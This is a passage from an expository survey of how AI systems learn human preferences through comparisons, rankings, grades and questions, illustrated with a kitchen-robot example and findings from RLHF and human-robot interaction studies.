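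The method satisfies her wish without finding out what it is. If she didn't mind about the rug and only thought the chairs were in the way, the robot would still take B without asking, and waste two steps. It asks only when it can't satisfy every possible expectation at once. This is a cautious way to handle the difference between what a person expects and what they want, and it probably suits tasks like avoiding a rug better than urgent errands.

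Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of small grid world, where it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the layout. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, violated expectations in almost every setting, averaging between 0.9 and 6 violations. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method of asking about side effects solved none of the problems within half an hour. However, a program with access to the right answers, rather than a person, answered the questions. The agent also had an exact account of the respondent's false beliefs about the world, which a real robot would first have to find out.

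### Goals and mistakes look alike

Inverse planning needs an assumption about how well the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't supply it. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the person's policy, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same policy.

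Suppose the respondent always takes route B. Here are four explanations:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| 10 for arriving, −1 per step, −2 per rug tile | Picks the best route |
| −10 for arriving, +1 per step, +2 per rug tile | Picks the worst route |
| Nothing | Takes route B whatever she wants |
| To make each move of route B for its own sake | Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

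All four predict her behaviour perfectly. Further observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every state. Whatever policy the learner chooses for the robot, some reward function that fits her behaviour would give that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The second explanation only reverses two signs in the first, so the two are about equally simple. The third and fourth are close to the simplest possible, since a program that contains her policy needs little more to produce them. A realistic account of a person would have to include all her particular biases, such as how much an irrelevant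 number affects what she would pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she would pay for wine. This probably makes it longer than the absurd explanations, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step only informally and call it a conjecture.

Nobody would seriously believe that the respondent wants dirty rugs and is bad at dirtying them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about one another that come from neither observation nor a preference for simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a small number of them into the learner. The theorem therefore leaves room for learning preferences, but someone has to choose the assumptions, and a learner that predicts a person perfectly may still be wrong about what she wants.

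Asking her doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because an answer is also behaviour. A person who always picked the worst route for her purposes might pick the worst answers too. The learner still has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth, which seems a much weaker assumption than that she plans well.

### Holding the goal fixed

One reply is to study the planner where the goal is already known. Zhang and colleagues told their viewers what the robot was trying to build, so an odd action could not mean that the robot was building something else. A learner can likewise study a respondent on a task with a known goal. The person who meant to take route B but always clipped one tile looked as if she had a w of 1. If the robot first asks her to steer along a line on a bare floor and she drifts off it by one tile every time, the learner can attribute the clipped tile to bad steering. The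 learner still has to assume that she steers the same way when there is a rug.

Other researchers add assumptions about the kinds of mistake people make. Random error, the usual assumption, can't account for a tile that she clips every time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite models that estimate a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. These models can separate preferences from biases only as far as they include the biases the person really has.

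The most direct remedy for predictions is to include the goal in the question: "What would an intelligent agent do if it wanted exactly what you want?" If the respondent says the agent would go round the rug, the learner can conclude that w is at least 1, as it could from a demonstration, but the respondent doesn't have to use the controls.

The supervisor can still only predict from what she knows. If she has confused the two switches, she would say that an intelligent agent presses the left one, when the safe one is on the right. A learner should therefore also ask what she expects to happen after the agent presses it.

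## Ranking trajectories, from 2011

A respondent who compares two trajectories can see what the agent did in each, so she doesn't have to predict anything. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks that people can judge but not necessarily demonstrate. For example, few people could steer a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts went better.

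Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published *Preference-based policy learning* in 2011, and in later work they asked for preferences between whole trajectories in fairly small problems. In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli based a similar method on pairs of trajectory segments, although a program rather than a person gave the answers in their experiments.

### Closing in on the rug penalty

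If the respondent in the kitchen never makes a mistake, each comparison between two of the four routes gives the learner an inequality.

| Answer | What it implies | What it says about w |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 4 > 6 − 2w | Above 1 |
| B over C | 4 > 5 − w | Above 1 |
| B over D | 4 > 1 | Nothing |
| C over A | 5 − w > 6 − 2w | Above 1 |
| C over D | 5 − w > 1 | Below 4 |
| A over D | 6 − 2w > 1 | Below 2.5 |

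"B over A" and "A over D" together put w between 1 and 2.5, and the other four answers don't narrow that range. A demonstration of route B gave the same lower limit but no upper one. The upper limit comes from her choice of A over D, the detour that nobody wants. She accepts two dirty tiles to save five steps, so a dirty tile must matter less to her than two and a half steps.

Her full ranking (B, C, A, D) implies all six answers, so it gives the same range. To narrow the range further, someone has to supply other routes. If she prefers a seven-step detour that avoids the rug to route A, w is above 1.5. If she finds an eight-step detour exactly as good as A, w is 2.

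### A formula for fallible answers

People do make mistakes. The usual way to allow for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Applied to trajectories, it gives the probability that the respondent prefers σ₁ to σ₂ as

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = e^R(σ₁) / (e^R(σ₁) + e^R(σ₂))

where R is the return and ≻ means "is preferred to". This is the same exponential rule that described imperfect demonstrations, but with only two options to choose from. Only the difference between the returns matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. At a w of 2, the respondent picks B over A 88% of the time and A over D 73% of the time.

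The learner fits its reward model by minimising a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers people actually gave:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

The sum covers all the comparisons. If she chose σ₁, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and if she called it a tie, both are 0.5. Here is the loss for several values of w after she says "B over A" and "A over D" once each.

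| w | Loss from "B over A" | Loss from "A over D" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.01 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 1.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

The best fit is 1.75, halfway between the two limits from the error-free case. Values outside those limits are now unlikely instead of impossible, so one wrong answer can't rule out the true value, as it could with the yes-or-no questions about reward bounds. In practice, the reward model is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers in place of the single w, but the loss is the same.

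The standard extension to longer rankings, the *Plackett–Luce model*, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The respondent picks the best of the four routes, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two:

P(B, C, A, D) = e^R(B)/(e^R(A) + e^R(B) + e^R(C) + e^R(D)) × e^R(C)/(e^R(A) + e^R(C) + e^R(D)) × e^R(A)/(e^R(A) + e^R(D))

When w is 2, this comes to 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73, or about 31%. Her ranking is most probable when w is about 2.0. This estimate is so close to the truth partly by luck, since a single ranking is still very little data. A learner can also split a ranking of four into its six pairs and use the Bradley–Terry loss, as OpenAI did with rankings of answers from its language model InstructGPT.

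### Comparing clips of one or two seconds

Before 2017, these methods had worked only on simple problems. Christiano and colleagues applied them to simulated robots and Atari video games, where an agent may need thousands of hours of practice and nobody could watch it all. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and trains on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person as video clips.
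3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the answers so far.

The clips last between one and two seconds. The respondent can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards "can't tell" answers. She takes three to five seconds over each pair. Like ReQueST, the program uses a group of neural networks as its reward model and shows her the pairs on which their predictions differ most. It also treats each answer as having a 10% chance of being random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

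| Tasks | Comparisons per task | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Contractors (an author for two tasks) |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Repeated backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Authors |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Authors |
| Staying level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Authors |

People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For the Atari games, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is 275,000 steps, or about 0.5% of the 50 million steps in a training run. Each task in the first two groups took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the backflip took less than an hour.

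To measure how good people's answers were, the team also trained agents with a simulated respondent, which always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. People's answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated respondent's to equally efficient, depending on the task, but people did better at teaching a four-legged robot to run. The contractors had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot was upright, and this was more useful to the learner than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

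The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent some guidance before it could overtake. It outperformed an agent trained the same way on the game's own score. In Q*bert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human respondents comes from a single training run, so small differences between human and simulated answers mean little.

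The timing of the questions also mattered. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what made behaviour good. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. If the respondent is still answering questions when this happens, she can rank the endless rallies lower.

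Comparisons also cover only what people can see. The standard reward functions for the simulated robots penalise large forces in the joints, but the team removed these penalties because the forces don't show up in a video. People judging a real kitchen robot from clips would likewise struggle to notice a motor slowly wearing out.

### What people compare

The formula above assumes that a respondent who watches two clips tends to prefer the one with the higher total reward. This total is called the *partial return* because it leaves out everything before and after the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. They measure this by a clip's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same start.

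Let V*(s) be the highest return that the agent could still earn from state s. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret of a segment is

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [partial return of σ + V*(end)]

It is zero if every move was the best available and positive otherwise. The two models then differ only in what goes into the same S-shaped curve:

Partial return: P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂)

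Regret: P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0.

Suppose the respondent watches two clips of the kitchen robot, each two steps long. In one, the robot wanders away from the sink across a bare floor. In the other, it starts in the middle of a rug and takes the best route to the sink, which crosses one more rug tile. With w = 2, the clips compare as follows.

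| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Chance of being preferred, by partial return | Chance of being preferred, by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders away from the sink | −2 | 4 | 88% | 2% |
| Leaves the rug by the best route | −4 | 0 | 12% | 98% |

The wandering robot has a regret of 4 because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Knox and colleagues give a similar example with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall, and the other escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because its crash comes after the clip ends, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

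The models make the same predictions about routes A to D. All four routes start in the same place and end at the sink, so the values of the start and end states cancel out. The choice between the models therefore matters mainly for clips cut from the middle of the agent's behaviour, the kind Christiano and colleagues used.

### Testing the two models on people

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and every move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

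| Model | Average loss on answers not used for fitting |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50:50 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts the answers better, but neither model predicts them very well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the respondent's actual answer a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. (Ties pull both figures down, because a tie has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.)

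A second test more clearly supports the claim that people consider more than the rewards inside the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the van that had ended up in a better position relative to where it started, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

The regret model also produced better learned rewards, but only when data was limited. With about 18 to 90 answers, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected purely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, its policies were worse than driving at random.

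The participants knew the exact value of everything on the map, so decisions were easier to judge than in most real tasks. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely where people have little expertise. The model is also harder to use, because calculating regret requires the best behaviour under every candidate reward function. The team approximated this from a set of policies prepared in advance, and left applying the model to large neural networks for future work.

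Instructions may also affect which model fits people's answers. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to consider only events they saw in it, and not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. Someone who followed those instructions would ignore the coming crash, so partial return might describe their answers fairly well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. Researchers have since tried training respondents to answer in line with a particular model.

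### What comparisons can miss

The choice of model also affects what the learner could find out from unlimited data. Under the partial-return model, adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't affect the comparison of two clips of equal length, because both totals change by the same amount. But it can change which behaviour is best. In the kitchen, a reward of −1 per step makes the robot hurry to the sink. If the learner mistakenly adds 2, each step earns +1, and the robot does best by carrying the cup around forever. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why researchers often make every episode the same length, which removes the problem.

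Error-free answers can also lack information the robot needs. Suppose a robot can play safe and earn nothing, or take a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is above 10. A respondent who compares outcomes and never errs will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The robot therefore can't learn from her answers whether to gamble.

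The standard gamble avoids this problem. Random errors also help, since a person picks the larger prize over the safe option slightly more reliably. If she judges by regret, the learner doesn't need her errors, because she prefers the clips in which the robot gambled if the prize is above 10, even the clip in which it lost.

### When labellers see the return and ignore it

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, found another gap between returns and preferences. Their method starts with a rough reward function, such as minus the distance between a robot's hand and an object, and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it:

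reward = initial guess + learned correction

In a study by Cao and colleagues, five volunteers answered 400 questions while a simulated robot arm learned to open a window. Each question showed animations of two segments side by side, with each segment's cumulative reward displayed above it as a reference for close cases. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers still chose the segment with the lower reward. Cao and colleagues explain that a segment can score well but look clumsy or indirect to a person.

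The paper shows that such cases exist but doesn't report how often they occurred. It is also unclear which model these cases favour. An indirect movement has high regret if a more direct one was available, as Knox and colleagues would expect. But the volunteers may have cared about smoothness, which the task's official reward function doesn't include. In that case they could have been adding up rewards in the usual way, using a different reward function from the one on the screen.

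This matters because a learner can be very sensitive to answers that count as mistakes under its model. Cao and colleagues also trained simulated arms to press a button, using a simulated respondent that gave the wrong answer in a fixed share of comparisons.

| Method | Success with 10% wrong answers | Success with 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Comparisons plus a hand-written initial guess | 98.8% | 46.0% |

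An agent that trained on the true reward succeeded every time. The wrong answers were spread evenly over easy and hard comparisons. People tend to make most of their errors on the hard ones, so this is probably a harsher test than most respondents would set. The initial guess helps because it gives the agent some idea of the task before anyone answers a question. In the window task with the five volunteers, agents also learned faster and succeeded more often with an initial guess than with comparisons alone.

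### Saying how much better

A comparison shows which route the respondent prefers but not by how much. She would answer "B over D" whether D is slightly too long or ridiculous. A comparison also doesn't show whether either route is any good, because she can call two routes a tie whether both are terrible or both are excellent. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) gives these as reasons to ask for more than a choice between two.

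One option is to ask how strong the preference is, on a scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". Wilde and colleagues tried this in 2021, and Kharyal and colleagues report that it outperformed plain comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss can already use such answers, because μ₁ and μ₂ can take any values that add up to 1. If the learner records a moderately strong preference for B over A as 0.88 and 0.12, the best-fitting w is 2.0. A plain "B over A" would have set no upper limit on w.

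But the learner has to assign a number to her words. If it records "slightly prefer B" as 0.6, the best-fitting w is 1.2, and if it records the same words as 0.8, the best-fitting w is 1.7. Ratings out of 10 had the same problem, which comparisons were supposed to avoid.

### Turning grades into rankings

Kharyal and colleagues ask for grades but use only their order. The respondent watches one trajectory at a time and labels it, for example, "bad" (0), "neutral" (1) or "good" (2). The learner then repeats these steps:

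1. It takes one trajectory from each grade.
2. It predicts their returns with the current reward model and ranks them from 0 upwards.
3. It squares the difference between each trajectory's predicted rank and its grade, and averages the results.
4. It adjusts the reward model to reduce that average.

Suppose that she grades route D as bad, C as neutral and B as good, and the learner's current guess is that w is 5. It predicts returns of 1 for D, 0 for C and 4 for B, so it ranks C at the bottom and D in the middle. Both are one place away from their grades, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. At any w between 1 and 4, the order is right and the loss is zero. (The actual method uses a smooth approximation to the ranks. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which would give the learner no hint about which way to adjust the rewards.)

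The new method allows trajectories in the same grade to have different returns, and it doesn't need a set return that counts as "good". An earlier method for learning from grades needed a boundary between each grade and the next, and pushed all the trajectories in a grade towards the same return. The grades can also change during training. Early on, when almost everything the agent does is bad, the respondent can use several grades of bad, and the learner can merge them once the agent improves.

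Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that agree with the order of the grades. The proof assumes that the respondent grades without error, so that every "good" trajectory has a higher return than every "neutral" one. This assumption fails if her standards drift.

In a study with human participants on two robot tasks, the method did better than the earlier one despite large differences between participants. The participants reported that grading took little mental effort, and Kharyal and colleagues also cite a finding that grading takes people less mental effort than comparing. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently. The two findings are compatible, because people can find a question easy and still answer it inconsistently.

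### Comparing groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has people compare whole groups of trajectories, so that each judgement gives more information. A program arranges the agent's recent behaviour in a circular chart, with similar trajectories next to each other. The respondent selects two groups, watches the clips, moves or removes any that don't belong, and says which group is closer to what she wants. She can follow the program's suggestions or choose her own groups.

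The program then turns her answer into pairwise comparisons. For groups of five and four trajectories, it draws five pairs, each with one trajectory from each group, so that every trajectory appears at least once. The team also tried using all 20 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often stopped improving at a mediocre level.

A preference between groups doesn't guarantee that every such pair is right. When w is 2, routes A and B have an average return of 3, and C and D have an average of 2, so the respondent might well prefer the first group. Both comparisons are correct if the program pairs A with D and B with C, but if it pairs A with C, it records "A over C", which is false and implies that w is below 1. This error is less likely when the trajectories within each group are similar.

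Ten experts with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both interfaces. They spent 21 minutes with each, teaching a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards.

| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The 86.7% counts the pairs that the program generated rather than the judgements that people made, so one decision about two groups of five adds five preferences to the total. The difference in the robots' returns is large but not statistically significant with ten participants. Using groups produced the better robot in seven of the ten cases.

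The team's simulations, with six tasks and five training runs per task, help separate the effect of the number of preferences from the effect of their quality. When every method had the same number of preferences, groups selected by the program led to worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups selected by the simulated respondent led to better policies than pairs, though not significantly. Most of the benefit of grouping therefore seems to come from collecting more preferences, with perhaps some from letting the respondent choose what to compare. The simulated respondent chose its groups by looking up the true returns, so a person who has to find groups by browsing a chart may choose less well.

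The experts rated the group interface as more efficient and useful, and the pairwise interface as easier to use. The participant whose robot performed best said that groups allowed more comparisons at once but took more mental effort. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the method for focused, well-trained users and for fewer than 200 trajectories at a time. They doubt that the chart would work for anything as varied as the output of a large language model.

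## Experiments on how people answer each kind of question, from 2012

Comparing groups of trajectories yielded more preferences than comparing pairs but was harder for the respondent. Other kinds of question can also differ in how much they reveal about preferences and how hard they are to answer. Even a question that could be very informative is of little use if the respondent misunderstands it or would answer it differently tomorrow.

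### What people ask when they have to learn

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question a robot can ask its teacher. In a *label query*, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a *demonstration query*, it moves to a starting position and asks the teacher to show it what to do from there. In a *feature query*, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

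The kitchen robot could drive along route C and ask "Was that right?", or park beside the rug and ask the respondent to steer it from there. It could also ask "Does it matter whether I touch the rug?" This feature query doesn't fit neatly into any of the six kinds of question, but it is the only one of the three that mentions the rug.

Cakmak and Thomaz studied which questions people themselves ask by having 12 people learn four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles like a sandwich. Participants watched two videos of each task, questioned the experimenter and then did the task with the objects in a new arrangement. Each participant asked roughly 41 questions in a session of around 25 minutes. Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%.

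Only 10% of the feature queries were open-ended questions about what value a feature could take, such as "How far do I lower it?" The rest were about whether a feature mattered, had to have a certain value or could have another one. In 62% of questions, people also pointed at something, held it up or acted out what they meant, for example by showing several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do the same with features that are hard to name, such as the angle of its wrist.

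Participants could replay the videos, so they had little reason to ask for another demonstration. With 12 people and four tabletop tasks, the exact percentages don't matter much, but a gap between 82% and 4% is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part.

### Clever questions and easy ones

People may not like answering the same questions they like to ask. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink by moving its arm through each action twice. Simon then asked two prepared questions about each skill. At the end, participants picked which kind of question was the smartest and which was the easiest.

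| Simon's question | Voted smartest | Voted easiest | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label ("Can I pour cereal like this?") | 3 | 10 | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration ("Can you show me how to add salt from here?") | 2 | 3 | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| Feature ("Can I pour at different heights?") | 13 | 5 | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

The preference for feature queries as the smartest was statistically significant, but the differences in ease were not, even though answering times varied widely. Label queries were the quickest to answer, but Simon had to pour the cereal before anyone could judge it, so label and feature queries each took about 17 seconds in total. Feature queries were also harder to understand, and the experimenter had to repeat them for some participants. Without those cases, feature queries took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer.

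Each skill always came with the same kind of question, so some of the votes may have reflected the skill, which involved cereal, salt or soft drinks, rather than the kind of question. Cakmak and Thomaz also wrote the questions in advance, whereas a real learner would have to generate its own. They consider feature queries the hardest kind to generate in a form that people can interpret.

Each kind of question can miss useful information. One teacher said yes to a label query but noted afterwards that the movement would only work with a full box of cereal. A yes-or-no answer couldn't include that condition, and several participants doubted that the robot would understand anything longer. Demonstrations can leave out movements that a teacher would approve. One of Simon's label queries showed a good way to pour that no teacher had demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to move into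 that position.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010), people found a robot more intelligent and easier to teach when it asked questions. But they sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad, and they did not enjoy being asked questions constantly.

### The effort of answering

Eighteen votes on ease are weak evidence about effort. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) measured effort with 144 people recruited online. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captions for photographs. Each person answered five questions of each of four kinds.

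| Kind | Spacecraft | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Land it using the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Categorising | Give a video thumbs up or down | Give a caption thumbs up or down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a video | Mark the parts of the picture that justify a caption |

"Evaluating" has a narrow meaning here. Judging a whole outcome, in the sense used so far, is closest to categorising.

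While answering each question, participants had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. A slow reaction suggests that the question is taking up much of a person's attention. Participants also rated their mental effort and their confidence in each answer.

Participants rated evaluating as the hardest kind of question in both tasks, and it took the longest. With the spacecraft, they found sorting harder than categorising, and sorting took longer than categorising or showing. They were also more confident about showing and categorising than about sorting and evaluating. These results don't support the common idea that comparing two options is easier than giving a demonstration. But the spacecraft had only four controls, and comparing might well be easier when a demonstration requires coordinating all the joints of a robot arm.

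With the photographs, people reacted fastest to the pink circle while evaluating, the kind of question they rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people who spent longer on a question had more chances to attend to the circle. With the spacecraft, people reacted more slowly while showing than while categorising, perhaps partly because their fingers were already busy on the keys. So it's unclear whether the circle measured mental load well, and a designer who relied on it alone would draw the wrong conclusion about what people find tiring.

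People in the spacecraft task, when asked which kind of question they would choose, ranked showing first, then sorting, categorising and evaluating. In the photograph task the order was categorising, sorting, showing and evaluating. The favourite in each task came third in the other, so results from one toy task are a poor guide to what people will prefer in another. The experiment measured time and confidence but not whether the answers were any good for training, and people can be confident in bad answers.

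### Letting the respondent see what the robot has learned

A respondent also draws conclusions from the questions. Suppose the kitchen robot has already learned to stay off the rug and is only unsure how high to carry the cup. It shows her one route that avoids the rug, with the cup held low, and another that crosses it, with the cup held high. Her answer may help the robot, but she will probably think it still hasn't learned to stay off the rug.

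Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, propose choosing questions for both purposes at once. The robot picks the pair of trajectories with the highest value of

information the robot expects to gain + λ × probability that the respondent correctly infers what it has learned

where λ sets how much the second purpose counts. To estimate that probability, the robot needs a model of how people read its questions. The model assumes that people expect a question to look like the robot's current behaviour:

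P(question | z) ∝ e^(−d²)

Here z is the list of the average and spread of each feature in the behaviour the robot would now choose. The distance between z and the corresponding list for the two trajectories in the question is d.

Suppose the robot would touch 0 rug tiles, with no spread, and carry the cup at an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. If it shows two routes that avoid the rug, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the averages and spreads match z exactly and d² is 0. If the higher route also crosses two rug tiles, the average and spread of the tile count are both 1, so d² is 2. Under the model, the question is then about seven times less likely to come from a robot that has learned about the rug.

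A question that only reveals what the robot is unsure about can be useless for learning. For example, the robot might ask a person to choose between two trajectories, one that carries a cup low and then high, and another that carries it high and then low. This shows the person that the robot is unsure about the height, but the average height is the same in both, so the robot can't learn from either answer which height the person prefers.

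In an online survey, 50 people watched questions that the robot had chosen purely to reveal its knowledge, and correctly worked out which of three preferences it was still unsure about. Habibian and colleagues then used a real robot arm to compare the combined method with one that only maximised information. Ten people taught the robot three tasks by answering eight questions for each method. They saw no significant difference in how well the robot ended up behaving, but found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing.

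Ten other people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions. With the questions chosen only for information, participants never became confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With the combined questions, they stopped after about six. In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants noticed this with the combined questions, but the other questions left them unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned.

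The groups were very small, and each task had only a few preferences to learn, all of which the robot could already measure. The effect on stopping is still worth taking seriously because the two methods differed so clearly. It also means that a system that learns well can waste people's time if it appears not to be learning.

Under either method, some participants found it hard to choose between two trajectories that each satisfied a different preference. For example, one trajectory might stack the dishes properly but carry them too high, while the other carried them at the right height but didn't stack them properly. The researchers had expected people to choose based on the preference that mattered more to them, but some didn't know which part of the question to answer.

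### How much better, or how sure

The wording of the answers can also confuse people. In Stanford ILIAD's *Drink Delivery Experiment*, people train a robot to serve a drink according to five factors, including the robot's speed and whether it carries the drink over a hot stove. The instructions describe 36 questions of three types.

| Type | Number | What the respondent sees | How she answers |
|---|---|---|---|
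| Scale | 23 | Two trajectories | Moves a slider towards the better one, further if it is much better |
| Choice | 10 | Two trajectories | Moves the slider fully to one side, or leaves it in the centre |
| Ordinal | 3 | One trajectory | Says how far it fits her preferences, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |

For the kitchen respondent, whose w is 2, route B is worth 1 point more than C and 3 points more than D, so she should move the slider further when she compares B with D than when she compares B with C.

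The instructions warn that the slider does not measure uncertainty. If two trajectories are identical except that one is slightly faster, a person may be certain which she prefers but should still move the slider only a little. Participants must take a two-question quiz before they start, and one question is about what the slider means.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't separate the size of a difference from a person's certainty about it. Under the model, a person who sees a small difference will often choose the worse option. If the faster trajectory is worth 0.2 points more to her, a β of 1 gives only a 55% chance that she will choose it. Someone who is certain will choose it every time, and fitting the model with that β will then give a large difference from her choices and a small one from her slider. A β of about 20 would fit both answers, so the learner may need a different rationality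 parameter for each kind of question.

### When ratings and rankings disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested on a large scale whether two kinds of question give the same result. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as a third option. They then turned the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4.

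The comparisons disagreed with the ratings in 58% of 500 cases judged by humans and 59.4% of about 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the team used as a cheaper judge. Picking at random among the three options would produce disagreement about 67% of the time, so these figures are not far from chance.

Not every disagreement is a reversal, since rating both answers a 6 and then preferring one of them also counts. About 80% of ratings were above 4, which left little room to tell good answers apart. The disagreements also tended to involve answers that people saw as close in quality. Some of the 58% is ordinary noise, because people often disagreed with each other even when the question stayed the same. A fourth person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half marks when just one side said "equal".

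The rest seems to come from the kind of question asked. When Bansal and colleagues looked at individual cases, they found that some people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw both together. The gamblers were inconsistent in a similar way when they put a higher price on one bet but chose the other.

The kind of question also affects which model seems better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of several answers by Alpaca. People then compared the picks with answers from a reference model. The table shows how far each method was ahead of plain Alpaca.

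| How people judged | Trained on choices | Trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 11.2% | 5.3% |
| By rating | 4% | 5% |

A company that judged answers by choosing between them would clearly prefer the reward model trained on choices, which has a large lead in the first row. A company that judged by rating would see only the 1-point gap in the second row, which is too small to show that training on ratings works better by that measure. Alpaca is also very weak by 2026 standards, and people may compare the answers of stronger models differently.

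### Fitting people to the formula

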